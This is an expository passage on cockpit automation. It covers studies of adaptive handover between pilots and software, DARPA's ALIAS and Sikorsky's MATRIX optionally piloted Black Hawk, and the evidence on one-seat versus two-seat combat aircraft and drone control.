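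Other results raise doubts about how much it helps to let the machine time the handover. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) changed the level of automation according to either the operator's performance or a clock. The two groups performed about equally well, although the level changed more often in the performance-based group. In air traffic control, *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* reports that more adaptive support frustrated participants and lowered their acceptance, without improving their workload ratings. The study suggests that software should combine information for controllers and leave the decisions to them.

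The type of task may matter too. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes an air traffic experiment in which the computer either suggested changes in automation to 40 novices or imposed them. The prediction was that imposed changes would suit the automation of analysis and decisions, because considering a suggestion would interrupt a person's thinking, and that suggestions would suit the automation of gathering information and carrying out actions. On that reasoning, a suggestion would disrupt a copilot choosing a combat position more than one steering a sensor. The prediction conflicts with the advice from the other air traffic study, which was to keep machines out of decisions altogether.

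| Study | Participants | Task | Who initiated the change | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 Army aviators | Four cockpit-like tasks on a desktop | Software imposed or suggested it | Better comprehension with suggestions, no reliable difference in workload |
| Bailey and colleagues | 72 students analysed, in two experiments | Tracking, fuel, gauges and remembering displays | Brain signal or a button | Similar performance, lower workload with the brain signal |
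| First Swiss-funded experiment | 36 people | Process control in noise and quiet | Event, performance or operator | No clear difference in performance, more confidence when operators chose |
| Second Swiss-funded experiment | 60 people | Process control in noise and quiet | Operator, with or without a prompt | Slight advantage when operators had to choose |

### What could reconcile the results

Training is one possible explanation. Bailey's students practised for 20 minutes, while people in the Swiss-funded experiments trained for three or four hours. Someone who is still learning to track a target has little attention left for deciding when to automate the tracking. The Army aviators were experienced pilots but beginners at the desktop tasks, which they had to perform at 60% or better before the test. Their flying experience may have helped them divide their attention, but the study had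 no comparison group without that experience.

The severity of the overload probably matters too. The Army aviators rated their workload during the task at a little over 5 out of 10, on average. They were busy but could still answer a suggestion, so the experiment provides little evidence about a copilot who no longer notices the switch. A fair test would raise the workload in steps until pilots stopped answering, and compare the two kinds of handover at each step.

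The experiments supporting voluntary handover tested alert volunteers, so they cannot settle what software should do when a pilot is unconscious, and they are not evidence against emergency takeovers. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced handovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision or loss of control. They want the system to justify each handover clearly and make it easy for the pilot to take back control.

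The remaining factor is time. In all these experiments, participants who missed an offer lost some points but could recover. In Inagaki's example of an engine failure during take-off, a pilot who answers late may have no chance to recover.

### Consent, veto and prior authorisation

Designers have options between leaving the handover to the pilot and forcing it. As in the British Cognitive Cockpit, the system can ask for the pilot's consent, allow a limited time for a veto, or act on an authorisation given before flight.

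None of the comparisons reports how long people took to answer an offer, so any figure in seconds is an estimate. As a rough guide, participants in the Army study had five seconds to notice a light and press a button, and ten to answer a request for a workload rating, which came with a light and a tone. An offer to take over the sensor scan calls for a similar response plus a decision, so five to ten seconds seems reasonable.

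| Option | If the crew does not answer | Time the crew needs at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The machine does nothing | About 5 to 10 seconds |
| Veto within a time limit | The machine acts when the limit expires | About 5 to 10 seconds |
| Authorisation before flight | The machine acts at once | None |

A veto needs as much time as consent because the pilot still has to notice the message, understand it and decide. If the limit is two seconds, a busy pilot has no practical chance to veto. The Army's model predicted workload five seconds ahead, so a slow answer would come after the busy period had begun. Software that forecasts workload from a mission plan could send the message a minute earlier.

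The machine also needs time to detect the problem. Bailey's engagement index covered 20 seconds of data, so ten seconds after a sudden change, half of that data would still be from before it. Authorising the handover before flight removes the wait for an answer but not this delay.

An invented example illustrates the effect of unanswered proposals under each option. Suppose the software proposes 100 handovers during attacks, and 80 of them would help. The copilot answers half of the proposals in time, always correctly.

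| Option | Helpful handovers made | Helpful handovers missed | Unwanted handovers made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Veto within a time limit | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Authorisation before flight | 80 | 0 | 20 |

Requiring consent blocks 40 helpful handovers, while allowing a veto lets through 10 unwanted ones. The veto is therefore better unless an unwanted handover does more than four times as much harm as a missed one. If the copilot answered 90% of the proposals, these numbers would fall to 8 and 2, but the ratio would still be four to one. A busier copilot therefore makes both options worse but does not change which is better.

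Whether consent or a veto works better depends on the accuracy of the trigger. If only a third of the proposals were helpful, consent would miss about 17 helpful handovers and the veto would let through about 33 unwanted ones. The veto would then be better only if a missed handover did more than twice as much harm as an unwanted one. Software with an unreliable trigger should therefore usually ask for consent, unless missing a handover could be fatal.

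The example leaves out the effort of answering and any harm done while the machine waits for a veto. It also assumes that the copilot is equally likely to answer good and bad proposals. In practice, a copilot might object quickly if the software tried to take a sensor out of use at the wrong moment, which would make the veto safer than it is in the example.

Authorisation before flight takes no time during the handover itself, but the crew still has to notice the handover. The Army pilots' lower comprehension scores under forced handover suggest that they often did not. A spoken announcement, like the one in the Munich helicopter simulator, could alert the crew without requiring an answer. The Army study did not test forced handover with such an announcement, so it cannot show how much of the lost comprehension one would restore.

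## ALIAS and the optionally piloted Black Hawk

In 2014 DARPA began the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) programme to give a machine most of one crew member's job for a whole flight, whereas people in the handover experiments passed it single tasks for a few minutes at a time. ALIAS was to be a removable kit that would let a smaller crew fly an aircraft already in service. According to DARPA's *ALIAS Seeks to Provide Portable, Flexible Advanced Autopilot Capabilities* (2014), emergencies could put extreme workload on even well-trained crews, and new avionics and software could cost tens of millions of dollars per aircraft.

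The developers had to solve three technical problems:

- Operating the aircraft. The kit had to work an existing aircraft with as few modifications as possible, ideally from inside the cockpit.
- Learning the aircraft. The developers needed a quick way to give the software each type's procedures and handling characteristics, so that they could move the kit from, say, a transport aeroplane to a helicopter.
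- Taking orders. The pilot would give high-level instructions by touch or voice and leave the constant small corrections to the machine.

DARPA wanted to turn the pilot from a systems operator into a "mission supervisor", free of tasks that demand constant vigilance. But supervising a reliable machine also takes vigilance, and the gauge-monitoring experiments suggest that people do it poorly.

DARPA awarded three contracts for ALIAS in March 2015, according to *ALIAS Prepares for Accelerated Take-Off* (2015). By the end of 2016, Sikorsky and Aurora Flight Sciences had each flown an automation kit in two aircraft, and DARPA's *ALIAS Pushes the Envelope on Aircraft Automation* (2016) announced that Sikorsky would continue into the third phase. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Sikorsky to perfect cockpit automation kits for fixed-wing aircraft and helicopters* (2017) suggested that such kits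 could eliminate the need for copilots in at least 80% of the US military's multi-crew aircraft types, though no one had yet reported a mission in which a kit replaced a copilot.

### A robot in the copilot's seat

Smithsonian Magazine's *Siri, Land the Plane* describes how Aurora's kit used a robotic arm to turn dials, flip switches and move throttles in a Boeing 737 simulator, much as a person would. A camera on the arm checked that each setting was correct. The pilot could order a new altitude, speed or heading by tablet or by voice. The software could also produce a checklist and help complete it.

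The system's connection to the controls varied by aircraft. In some, the robot gripped the control yoke, and in the 737 simulator the software also connected directly to the autopilot. Aurora's process for learning a new aircraft type, which The Engineer's *Autonomous system earns wings on multiple aircraft* calls "knowledge acquisition", was meant to take no more than 30 days. Fitting the kit to another aircraft of the same model with an identical cockpit would then take less than a day.

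In 2017 Aurora used the 737 simulator to demonstrate the kit landing the aircraft after a pilot became incapacitated. The kit set up the landing, as a copilot would, and the airliner's existing automatic landing system flew it. ASDNews (2017) also reports a test in a real Diamond DA42, a small twin-engined aeroplane, in which the kit ran the cockpit procedures and "landed" at an imaginary site 3,000 feet up while a safety pilot supervised. An Aurora vice-president said the system significantly reduced crew workload, but the report gives no measurements.

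The arm moved slowly in the 737 demonstration, which Aurora's programme manager attributed to caution in a new setting. A major advantage of the arm was that the aircraft needed little rewiring. The equipment for the 737 weighed only 44 pounds, much less than a copilot and a seat, but it occupied the copilot's place, so an air force that wanted two pilots for a difficult mission would first have to remove it.

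### MATRIX and fly-by-wire

Sikorsky's system, called MATRIX, controls the aircraft from behind the instrument panel. The version that Sikorsky flew in 2016 fitted under the cabin floor and connected to the aircraft's mechanical, electrical and diagnostic systems. In the later Black Hawks, it works through fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's movements as electrical signals to a computer that moves the rotor controls. MATRIX can send the same signals directly, so it does not need a robot hand to move the cockpit controls.

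This leaves both seats free, so an army can decide before each mission how many pilots to send. It also gives the crew less to see, because there is no robotic arm that a pilot can watch reaching for the wrong switch. A fly-by-wire system therefore needs a display or a voice to indicate what it is about to do.

The optionally piloted Black Hawk requires a much larger modification than DARPA first had in mind. Lockheed Martin, which owns Sikorsky, reports in *DARPA Taps Sikorsky to Add Autonomy to U.S. Army-Owned Black Hawk Helicopter* (2024) that DARPA awarded $6 million to install MATRIX in one Army aircraft. That amount appears to exclude the fly-by-wire controls, for which Sikorsky had supplied hardware and engineering support in 2020. A fleet-wide conversion might cost less per aircraft, but an award for a single aircraft does not show how much less.

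### How the crew and MATRIX divide the work

To deliver ammunition to a clearing, for example, the pilot selects a take-off, a destination and a landing area on a tablet. MATRIX then plans and flies the route. Cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, detect wires, towers and vehicles on the way. The lidar also helps the software find a safe spot within the landing area. I-Connect007's *U.S. Army Tests DARPA Autonomous Flight System, Pursuing Integration with Black Hawk* (2018) describes a demonstration in which the software shifted the landing to avoid a parked truck.

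The pilot can also fly more directly. Breaking Defense's *DARPA, Army Test Optionally Manned Helicopter (It's Not A.I.)* (2018) describes the choices, summarised here.

| Method | What the pilot does | What MATRIX does |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet | Selects a task, such as flying to a place or landing in an area | Plans and flies it, and avoids obstacles |
| Inceptor, a device like a joystick | Commands a movement of the helicopter | Works out and makes the control adjustments |
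| Manual control | Flies the helicopter | Monitors the flight, and can take over to prevent a crash |

A person on the ground may also have a tablet. In simulated pickups of cargo and casualties, a loadmaster on the ground and a pilot on board each gave their own directions, and the computer mediated between them. Rank settles who has authority in a two-seat cockpit, but in this arrangement the crew has to know whose instruction the software will follow if, for example, the loadmaster wants the helicopter nearer the trees and the pilot wants it further away.

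Most of this is adaptable automation. The crew decides how much to hand over and when to take it back, as in the Army's RASCAL flights. Sikorsky calls this "pilot directed autonomy", according to Mönch's *MATRIX Technology Aids Decision-Making and Facilitates Reduced Crew*. The last entry in the table is the exception. According to Breaking Defense, MATRIX stays partly active even under full manual control and can take over at any time if the crew is about to crash. That function is adaptive, like the F-16's ground-collision system, but it has no comparable published record of preventing crashes.

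The number of pilots is a separate setting that someone chooses before the flight. Lockheed Martin's *MATRIX™ Technology* describes a Sikorsky pilot turning a cockpit switch from two to zero and walking away from a Black Hawk, which then ran its checks, started its engines and took off. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft can also fly with a reduced crew, so there is presumably a setting for one pilot. The aircraft does not change the setting itself when a pilot is tired or overloaded.

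Sikorsky chose not to use machine learning. Its software is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. This makes the software easier to test and certify, and it lets engineers reproduce an error by replaying the recorded data. Determinism does not guarantee that the output is right, and the lidar input will never be exactly the same on two approaches to the same clearing.

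### From the S-76 to an empty cockpit

Sikorsky did much of the early flying in a modified S-76B, a commercial helicopter. In October 2018 it let Army pilots operate the aircraft at Fort Eustis, Virginia. According to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Army Pilots Fly Autonomous Sikorsky Helicopter in First-of-its-Kind Demonstration* (2018), this was the first time anyone outside Sikorsky had flown it as an optionally piloted helicopter. The software handled takeoff and landing, chose landing zones, and flew the helicopter low behind trees. One Army pilot had first used the tablet three days earlier.

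A non-pilot also operated the S-76 for almost an hour after 45 minutes of training, with test pilots on board. This is good evidence that the tablet is easy to use when everything works, but it does not show whether a non-pilot could handle situations that the tablet's options no longer fit, which is the harder part of a pilot's job.

On 5 February 2022, an older UH-60A Black Hawk equipped with MATRIX flew for 30 minutes over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody aboard (DARPA, *ALIAS*, 2026). DARPA says the system handled the whole mission, from pre-takeoff checks to landing, and responded to simulated system failures. DARPA does not identify the failures or say how the aircraft responded to each.

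The helicopter later flew more practical missions. At the Army's Project Convergence exercise in 2022, it carried supplies inside the cabin and slung underneath, again with nobody aboard. In July 2024 an operator directed it by tablet from both the cabin and the ground. The Marine Corps then tried it from Sikorsky's airfield in Connecticut. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* (2025) describes how a visiting team ordered the Black Hawk, eight miles away, to take off and deliver a load. Military pilots also flew missions in the simulator with MATRIX assisting, changing the flight path as they went.

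The best-known demonstration was in August 2025 at Northern Strike 25-2, a National Guard exercise in Michigan. Military Times reports that a Guardsman used a tablet to direct the Black Hawk as it carried a 2,900-pound water trailer slung underneath. AVweb's *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk* adds that the soldier was not an aviator and that the missions included a simulated medical evacuation. Moving a trailer tests flying, navigation and handling a swinging load. A real evacuation would also need someone to care for the patient, and perhaps to judge whether the landing site was still safe.

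### The Army's own aircraft

In March 2026 the Army accepted the H-60Mx, a newer UH-60M Black Hawk with fly-by-wire controls and MATRIX. DARPA called the transfer the capstone of ALIAS. Army test pilots and engineers were to test how well people could control the aircraft from the ground and how it performed in complex missions by itself, according to Aviation Today's *Army Accepts First Optionally-Piloted Black Hawk*. The Army does not appear to have published any results.

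The helicopter is the main testbed for the Strategic Autonomy Flight Enabler, or SAFE. This Army programme aims to develop one autonomy kit for the whole Black Hawk fleet, rather than a separate system for each model, and to build the same technology into future aircraft. According to the Army's announcement, printed in Alaska Native News' *Army Aviation Takes Major Leap With Delivery of First Autonomous-Ready Black Hawk*, the ALIAS kit includes a mission manager and software tools for adding other companies' programs and sensors. Sikorsky says it has installed MATRIX on the Army's A, L and M models (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy suite integrated on UH-60MX Black Hawk helicopter for U.S. Army*), so the software can evidently be moved between Black Hawk models.

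The Army also wants to apply the lessons to the MV-75 Cheyenne II, a tiltrotor assault aircraft that it plans to deliver to a first unit in fiscal year 2030. The MV-75 will have fly-by-wire controls from the start, which avoids the most invasive part of the Black Hawk conversion. In Defense Daily's *Army's Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75*, an Army general says that the H-60Mx work will speed up autonomy on the new aircraft. Sikorsky's general manager would not say which technology the Army intends to transfer, and Sikorsky's competitor Bell builds the MV-75. The Army may therefore carry over mainly interfaces, sensor choices and test experience.

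### Near Earth Autonomy's Black Hawk

The Army is also paying Near Earth Autonomy, a Pittsburgh company, to convert older UH-60L Black Hawks into cargo aircraft that need no pilot, under a separate $15 million deal made in 2025. The company's demonstrator, the RUC-60, uses its Captain software and a four-axis autopilot that moves the controls. The demonstrator made its first fully automated flight in the summer of 2025, according to FlightGlobal's *Near Earth Autonomy plans additional test flights of UH-60L autonomous demonstrator*.

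*Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports a more demanding set of flights at Tullahoma, Tennessee, on 19 November 2026. The helicopter took off and landed by itself, followed the terrain at 300 feet, and checked unprepared landing areas for slopes and other hazards. Operators on the ground sent it holding commands from more than 45 nautical miles away. The company plans further demonstrations in 2027.

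These flights strengthen the case that software can fly a cargo mission, since a second company has now done much of what Sikorsky did, using different equipment. However, this account also comes from the maker, Near Earth, and the aim is an empty cockpit, so the flights provide little evidence about how one pilot would share the work. The company's technology chief points out that removing the crew means autonomy has to take over responsibilities people rarely list as tasks, such as talking with troops on the ground during a fight.

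### Does an empty cockpit prove that one pilot is enough?

A helicopter that can fly a mission with no pilots should be able to fly the same mission with one, but this does not show that one pilot is enough for other missions. An army can send a helicopter on a supply run with no one aboard and accept that it may lose the aircraft. A helicopter with one pilot may also carry a dozen soldiers into a contested landing zone, and that pilot has to deal with whatever the software cannot.

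The table compares some of a second pilot's jobs with the evidence reported for ALIAS and its successors.

| Job of the second pilot | Evidence that the machine can do it |
|---|---|
| Fly while the other pilot is busy | Flights with nobody aboard |
| Watch for obstacles and find a landing spot | S-76 and RUC-60 flights |
| Respond to an equipment failure | Simulated failures on the ground and in the 2022 flight |
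| Take over from an incapacitated pilot | Aurora's landing in a 737 simulator |
| Talk with troops about a changing situation | Orders by tablet, but no reported test of conversation |
| Question the other pilot's plan | No reported test |

The automation does best on the tasks closest to flying. The last two tasks are also the hardest to score in a demonstration, so programme managers who need visible milestones have little reason to start with them.

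### The one workload measurement

When the Army accepted the H-60Mx in March 2026, it said the aircraft "dramatically reduces pilot workload", but it had not yet run its own test campaign. Workload measurements from flight are much scarcer than such claims. *Physiological and Subjective Responses of Pilots during Advanced Air Mobility Flight Testing* (Monk, Fettrow and colleagues, 2024) reports pilots' workload in the S-76 during NASA tests of software for avoiding other aircraft. Most of the 64 encounters involved a Black Hawk acting as an intruder or some other conflict on the planned route. The pilot flew the avoidance manoeuvre by hand in 18 encounters, approved an automatic one in 24, and watched the automation act without asking for approval in 12. In the remaining ten, the pilot only had to monitor the flight.

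After 57 of the encounters, the pilot rated workload on a scale from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (impossible). The ratings ranged from 3 to 7 and averaged 4.5. The averages for manual and automated encounters differed by about half a point, which could easily be due to chance. So the workload was manageable, but the study found no sign that automation reduced it.

The study was also a poor test of flying alone, because a safety pilot sat in the left seat with ultimate control of the aircraft and the researchers had briefed the pilots on every encounter. NASA's plan for the flights also put two pilots in the intruding Black Hawk. Only a couple of research pilots took part. The tests focused mainly on NASA's algorithms, and two of the four people who wrote the study worked for Lockheed Martin.

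In a finding relevant to handovers, pilots rated the ride as rougher when the automation manoeuvred without permission (5.8 out of 10) than when they flew the manoeuvre themselves (4.0). Monk and colleagues suspect that the automatic manoeuvres felt rougher because they were unpredictable and involved larger speed changes. A single pilot surprised by a sudden turn while reading a map has no other crew member to ask about it.

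### When the automation fails

Workload during a failure matters more than average workload, as some invented figures show. Suppose flying takes 35 seconds of attention a minute and the other cockpit work takes 45. Two pilots can split this easily. If MATRIX flies and a single pilot spends 8 seconds a minute checking it, that pilot has 53 seconds of work, which just fits. If the automation then fails, the pilot has 80 seconds of work a minute, plus the work of finding out what went wrong. In a crew of two, one pilot could take the controls while the other dealt with the fault.

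The reported failure tests of ALIAS examined whether the automation could cope when something else broke. In 2016 the developers simulated failures on the ground, and in 2022 the software handled simulated failures with nobody aboard. Flying with a crew of one also depends on what happens when the automation itself breaks, and no published account of ALIAS describes a test of that with a single pilot. DARPA lists redundancy among the system's features, which should make a total failure rare, but the list does not show how rare.

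Flight hours can't yet supply one. Lockheed Martin says that the optionally piloted Black Hawk had flown more than 700 hours autonomously by August 2025, without saying how many faults occurred. Suppose there had been no serious ones. A standard statistical rule gives the highest failure rate that would still be plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ hours flown without a failure.

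For 700 hours, the rule gives an upper limit of about one failure in 233 hours. To show that failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours, Sikorsky would need 300,000 hours without one. The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant and that the test flights resemble real missions, and both assumptions favour the demonstrations. No developer could prove a new system safe this way, so certification also relies on analysing the design, which is why deterministic software matters to Sikorsky.

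Nobody independent of the programme appears to have published an evaluation of MATRIX with one pilot aboard. Nearly everything known about the flights comes from DARPA, which paid for them, or from Sikorsky and its owner. Soldiers, Marines and reporters watched some of the demonstrations, so there is no reason to doubt that the helicopter flew as described, but sponsors and makers choose what to demonstrate and which numbers to release. The Army is better placed to run the missing comparison, in which the same pilots would fly the same missions in pairs and alone, with the automation failing unexpectedly.

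### Fewer pilots or more work

The Army might not remove a pilot even after a good result. AVweb reports that the service plans to cut thousands of aviation posts in 2026 and 2027 while it expands autonomous systems. But FlightGlobal describes a future in which helicopter pilots become "mission managers" who oversee air-launched drones.

Łysoń (2026), in *Jeden Black Hawk opanuje powietrzną watahę*, reports that the crews of a modified Army H-60M launched and controlled several drones during trials in California in July 2026. The trials used a different aircraft from the H-60Mx and did not involve a smaller crew, but they show where the attention that automation frees may go. In the example above, a lone pilot with MATRIX had 53 seconds of work a minute. If directing the drones took another 20 seconds, the total would be 73, and the second pilot would be needed again.

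## One seat or two in combat aircraft

Air forces and navies were debating whether one person could do the work of two long before optionally piloted helicopters existed. In the 1950s and 1960s, new radars and guided weapons gave fighter pilots more work than one person could handle, so designers added a second seat. Computers and better cockpits later allowed designers to remove it. They may now bring it back because someone has to direct drones.

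The central disagreement is over whether the second crew member only performs tasks or also checks the pilot. If the job is only to perform tasks, a machine that performs them makes the second seat unnecessary. But a pilot who needs checking will still need it after those tasks are automated, and automation may add to the checking because somebody has to check the machine too.

### What the second crew member does

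The US Navy calls this person a naval flight officer, and the US Air Force calls them a weapon systems officer. The table gives a rough estimate of how much of the job machines can now do.

| Duty | Machine's share | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Nearly all | Changing the route when the mission changes |
| Operating sensors | Most | Recognising a hidden or unexpected target |
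| Aiming and guiding weapons | Most | Choosing the target and deciding to fire |
| Electronic warfare, such as jamming radars | Part | Interpreting unfamiliar signals and setting priorities |
| Communications | Part | Talking with troops and commanders |
| Cross-checking the pilot | Part | Noticing that a correctly entered plan is a bad one |
| Offering a second judgement | Little or none | Nearly all of it |
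| Taking over from an incapacitated pilot | Part | Continuing the mission or bringing the aircraft home |

A second crew member can take over the flying only if their seat has flight controls. The rear cockpit of the F-15E has them, but the radar officer in the Navy's F-14 Tomcat had none and could do little for an unconscious pilot except eject both of them.

Electronic warfare shows how far automation can reduce a crew. The Navy's EA-6B Prowler, which jammed enemy radars, carried four people. Aviation Week's *Two Will Do* reports that McDonnell Douglas had 26 crews test in simulation whether two people could do the same job in a version of the Hornet. The company called the results "very favorable". It was judging its own proposal, but the Navy later replaced the Prowler with the two-seat EA-18G Growler.

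### The case for one seat

A second cockpit takes up space and weight that could be used for fuel. The two-seat F/A-18F Super Hornet, for instance, carries roughly 900 pounds less internal fuel than the single-seat F/A-18E.

Adding a navigator to each crew can substantially raise the cost of a force. In AGARD's *The Man-Machine Interface in Tactical Aircraft Design and Combat Automation* (1988), the proceedings of a NATO research symposium, Air Vice-Marshal John Walker of the Royal Air Force estimated this cost for 100 aircraft. With 1.5 crews per aircraft, the force needs 150 navigators at any time, or 3,000 navigator-years over a 20-year life. RAF aircrew served 18.3 years on average but spent only about a third of that time on the front line, so each navigator provided just over six front-line years. The force would therefore need 491 navigators, each costing about £1.6 million to train.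 Allowing for pay and pensions as well, Walker estimated that the money would buy 27 or 28 more aircraft at £20 million each.

By that comparison, 100 two-seaters have to be more useful than about 127 single-seaters to justify the second seat, provided the air force can find the extra pilots for the larger single-seat force.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *One Seat Versus Two* (1986), a defence of the single-seat F/A-18 Hornet, argues that a second seat puts another life at risk and usually makes the aircraft larger, which matters on a crowded carrier. It also argues that a lone pilot can decide faster. A Hornet pilot saw the radar picture directly, whereas the radar officer in a two-seat fighter of the time had to describe parts of it to the pilot over the intercom. Two fighters closing at 1,000 knots get about 2.6 kilometres nearer to each other during a five-second exchange, and either crew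 member may mishear the other.

The Hornet's designers reduced the need for a radar officer by putting the most urgent controls on the throttle and stick, so that the pilot could work the radar without letting go of either. Later single-seat fighters such as the F-35 go further by using data fusion to do much of what the second crew member used to do.

### The case for two

The same essay concedes that a Hornet's sensors can supply more information than the pilot can view, and that a single Hornet attacking alone against missile sites, jamming and enemy fighters would in most cases meet "almost certain disaster". But the Navy sends Hornets in pairs or fours, the essay argues, so other pilots share the lookout and the fighting. Flying in groups is a good answer for lookout, but a wingman cannot see that another pilot has typed in the wrong coordinates.

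The need to watch for attackers was once a strong argument by itself for a second seat. Walker cited a study in which the crews of 80% of aircraft shot down had not seen their attacker, and he described coming up unseen beside pilots who were studying their displays. A second crew member keeping watch would help, although less against a missile fired from far beyond visual range.

Peak workload can also make a pilot neglect flying the aircraft. *A Study of USN Aircrew Attitudes Regarding Technology's Ability* (Britt and Cain, 1993) cites a report that more than two-thirds of 34 accidents in the Red Flag combat exercises involved pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Automatic ground-collision avoidance has since weakened this argument for a second crew member in aircraft that have it, but it does not stop a pilot from bombing the wrong target.

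Catching that kind of mistake may be the best reason for a second seat, as long as the crew's conversation does not create too many new ones. Suppose a lone pilot makes four serious errors in every 100 attacks. If a partner catches three of them but misunderstandings over the intercom cause another, two errors remain, half as many as before. If the partner catches only one and misunderstandings cause one, the second seat brings no benefit.

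### Comparisons on the same mission

Few experiments have compared one person with two in the same combat aircraft. Britt and Cain describe a 1985 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Navy aircrews flew one-seat and two-seat versions of the F/A-18 in McDonnell's air-combat simulator, in five kinds of mission and against threats of varying severity. Overall, the two-seat crews scored better on a combined measure of survival and success. The significance level was 0.07, so a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the versions were really equal, whereas many researchers require 5% or less.

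Two-seat crews were not significantly better at night attack, and single pilots did slightly better at attack in bad weather, even though one would expect a second person to help most on these missions.

By contrast, General Dynamics simulated one-seat and two-seat F-16s on reconnaissance missions in 1987 and recommended two seats at night against heavy defences. It also suggested a design change that might let one pilot manage. Britt and Cain think the Navy's scenario may have made the threats easier to avoid. If so, the value of the second person depends on how hard the threats are to avoid, and an average over many missions will hide that variation.

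Britt, an Air Force fighter pilot, and Cain, a Navy bombardier, then surveyed 290 Navy pilots and flight officers from four types of aircraft. For each of six missions, they asked how likely the mission was to succeed and the crew to survive with one seat and with two. Respondents generally preferred the crew size they already flew with. Hornet pilots thought adding a flight officer would make success less likely in four of the missions, while crews of the other aircraft rated two-person crews higher in all six. The flight officers were judging the need for their own jobs, and most of the Hornet pilots had never flown operationally with a second person.

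The rankings are more informative than the ratings, because groups with opposite interests agreed on much of the order. Nearly every group ranked night or bad-weather attack and attack against heavy defences as the missions in which a flight officer contributes most to success. Even the F-14 crews, whose main job was fighting other aircraft, thought a second person contributed more to those attack missions than to their own.

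### A single-seat F-15E that nobody built

The Air Force instead asked what it would take to remove one person from an existing two-seat aircraft. In *Integrated Mission Precision Attack Cockpit Technology (IMPACT)*, Montecalvo, Rolek and colleagues (1994) had four fighter pilots compare three cockpits on one night mission. A command aircraft redirected the pilot to a Scud missile launcher on a bridge. The pilot had to enter a new route, evade a missile, map the target by radar, find the launcher, drop a laser-guided bomb and shoot down an enemy aircraft on the way out.

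| Cockpit | How the pilots assessed it | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Two-seat F-15E | Simulator, with an experimenter doing the weapon systems officer's job | Middle |
| Imaginary single-seat F-15E | The same simulator, with nobody to help | Highest |
| Advanced single-seat cockpit | A written account of the mission | Lowest, slightly below the two-seat F-15E |

The comparison between the top two rows is reasonable, though it involved only four pilots, and an experimenter following a script took the place of a real crew member. The bottom row is much weaker because the pilots imagined equipment that worked as described and never had to deal with a false target or a failed display.

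The pilots judged sensor fusion, data links, a helmet-mounted display and a sensor that turns with the pilot's head most important for reducing workload and improving the mission. Their list of options also included a version of the Pilot's Associate, which did not make the top four, so they apparently wanted better information more than advice.

Boucek, Orr and colleagues (1996), in *Integrated Mission/Precision Attack Cockpit Technology (IMPACT)*, then built part of such a cockpit, with a helmet display, a large map and warning sounds that seemed to come from the direction of the threat. Pilots spotted about 20% more threats than in a cockpit based on the F-15E, spotted them sooner, and reported less workload. Pilots flew both cockpits alone, so the experiment showed that the equipment helped a lone pilot but did not test whether that pilot could match a crew of two.

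Workload ratings also cannot measure the value of having a partner check for errors. A pilot who confidently attacks the wrong vehicle may report a low workload. Survival and success scores, like those in the Navy study, do reflect the errors a partner catches, but they don't separate that benefit from the benefit of sharing the work.

### The same aircraft with and without a second seat

Air forces have often chosen between one seat and two according to the mission. The F-15C has one seat and was built to fight other aircraft. The F-15E added low-level bombing at night and in bad weather, and a second seat for a weapon systems officer to run the sensors and weapons. According to *Manned Simulation Studies Of Aircrew Workload In The F-15 Dual Role Fighter* (1984), the manufacturer used simulations to develop the new crew stations and to show that crews could fly these missions with a manageable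 workload.

The Super Hornet's seating is harder to explain by mission, because the Navy bought the one-seat F/A-18E and the two-seat F/A-18F together and uses both for attack and air defence. This is partly because squadrons that gave up the two-seat F-14 generally received the F/A-18F, which kept their flight officers employed and made use of their experience. Britt and Cain quote an earlier study's complaint that "economic and political factors" mostly decide the number of seats. The Super Hornet does not prove that claim, and owning both versions also lets a commander assign two-person crews to the missions that need them.

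The F-15EX, the newest American version of the F-15, has two cockpits, but one pilot can fly it. The US Air Force bought it initially to replace single-seat F-15Cs. The rear seat can stay empty on an air-defence patrol and carry a second person on a more complicated mission. The air force pays for the second cockpit either way, and the second person is useful only if trained for the job.

### Who directs the drones

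Drones reopen the debate over one seat or two because they add work that earlier aircrews did not have. In 1993, an A-6 pilot in the Navy survey had described a similar pattern, in which technology made each task easier but new missions and weapons kept adding to the total workload.

The two-seat version of China's J-20 stealth fighter is the most visible case for a second seat. It appeared in 2021, and China displayed it at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Many analysts expect the person in the back to direct drones, but they infer this mostly from the design. China does not appear to have published an account of how the crew divides its work.

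The US Air Force has been testing whether one pilot can both fly a fighter and direct drones. In October 2025, according to the drone's maker, General Atomics, the pilot of a single-seat F-22 used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone over Nevada. The test showed that the connection worked but provided little evidence about workload, because directing one drone in a planned demonstration is much easier than directing several while under attack.

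An operator outside the fighter can also supervise a drone. Boeing reported that in a December 2025 test in Australia, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a large radar aircraft, supervised an MQ-28 drone and authorised it to fire a missile at a target drone. A two-seat F/A-18F flew with the MQ-28 and tracked the target. This arrangement spares the fighter crew some work, but it depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam.

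None of these demonstrations compared one fighter pilot with two, so air forces are choosing crew sizes for drone control with little published evidence. The crew size needed will depend largely on whether a pilot can direct several drones with short playbook calls or has to set waypoints for each one.

Replacing human wingmen with drones would also undercut the Naval Institute's main defence of the single seat, which was that other pilots in the formation could watch for threats and share the fight. If three of the four aircraft are drones, the pilot of the fourth has no human wingmen and no one in the back seat. The drones can add sensors, but they are unlikely to alert the pilot if the whole attack is a mistake.

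### A tanker with one pilot

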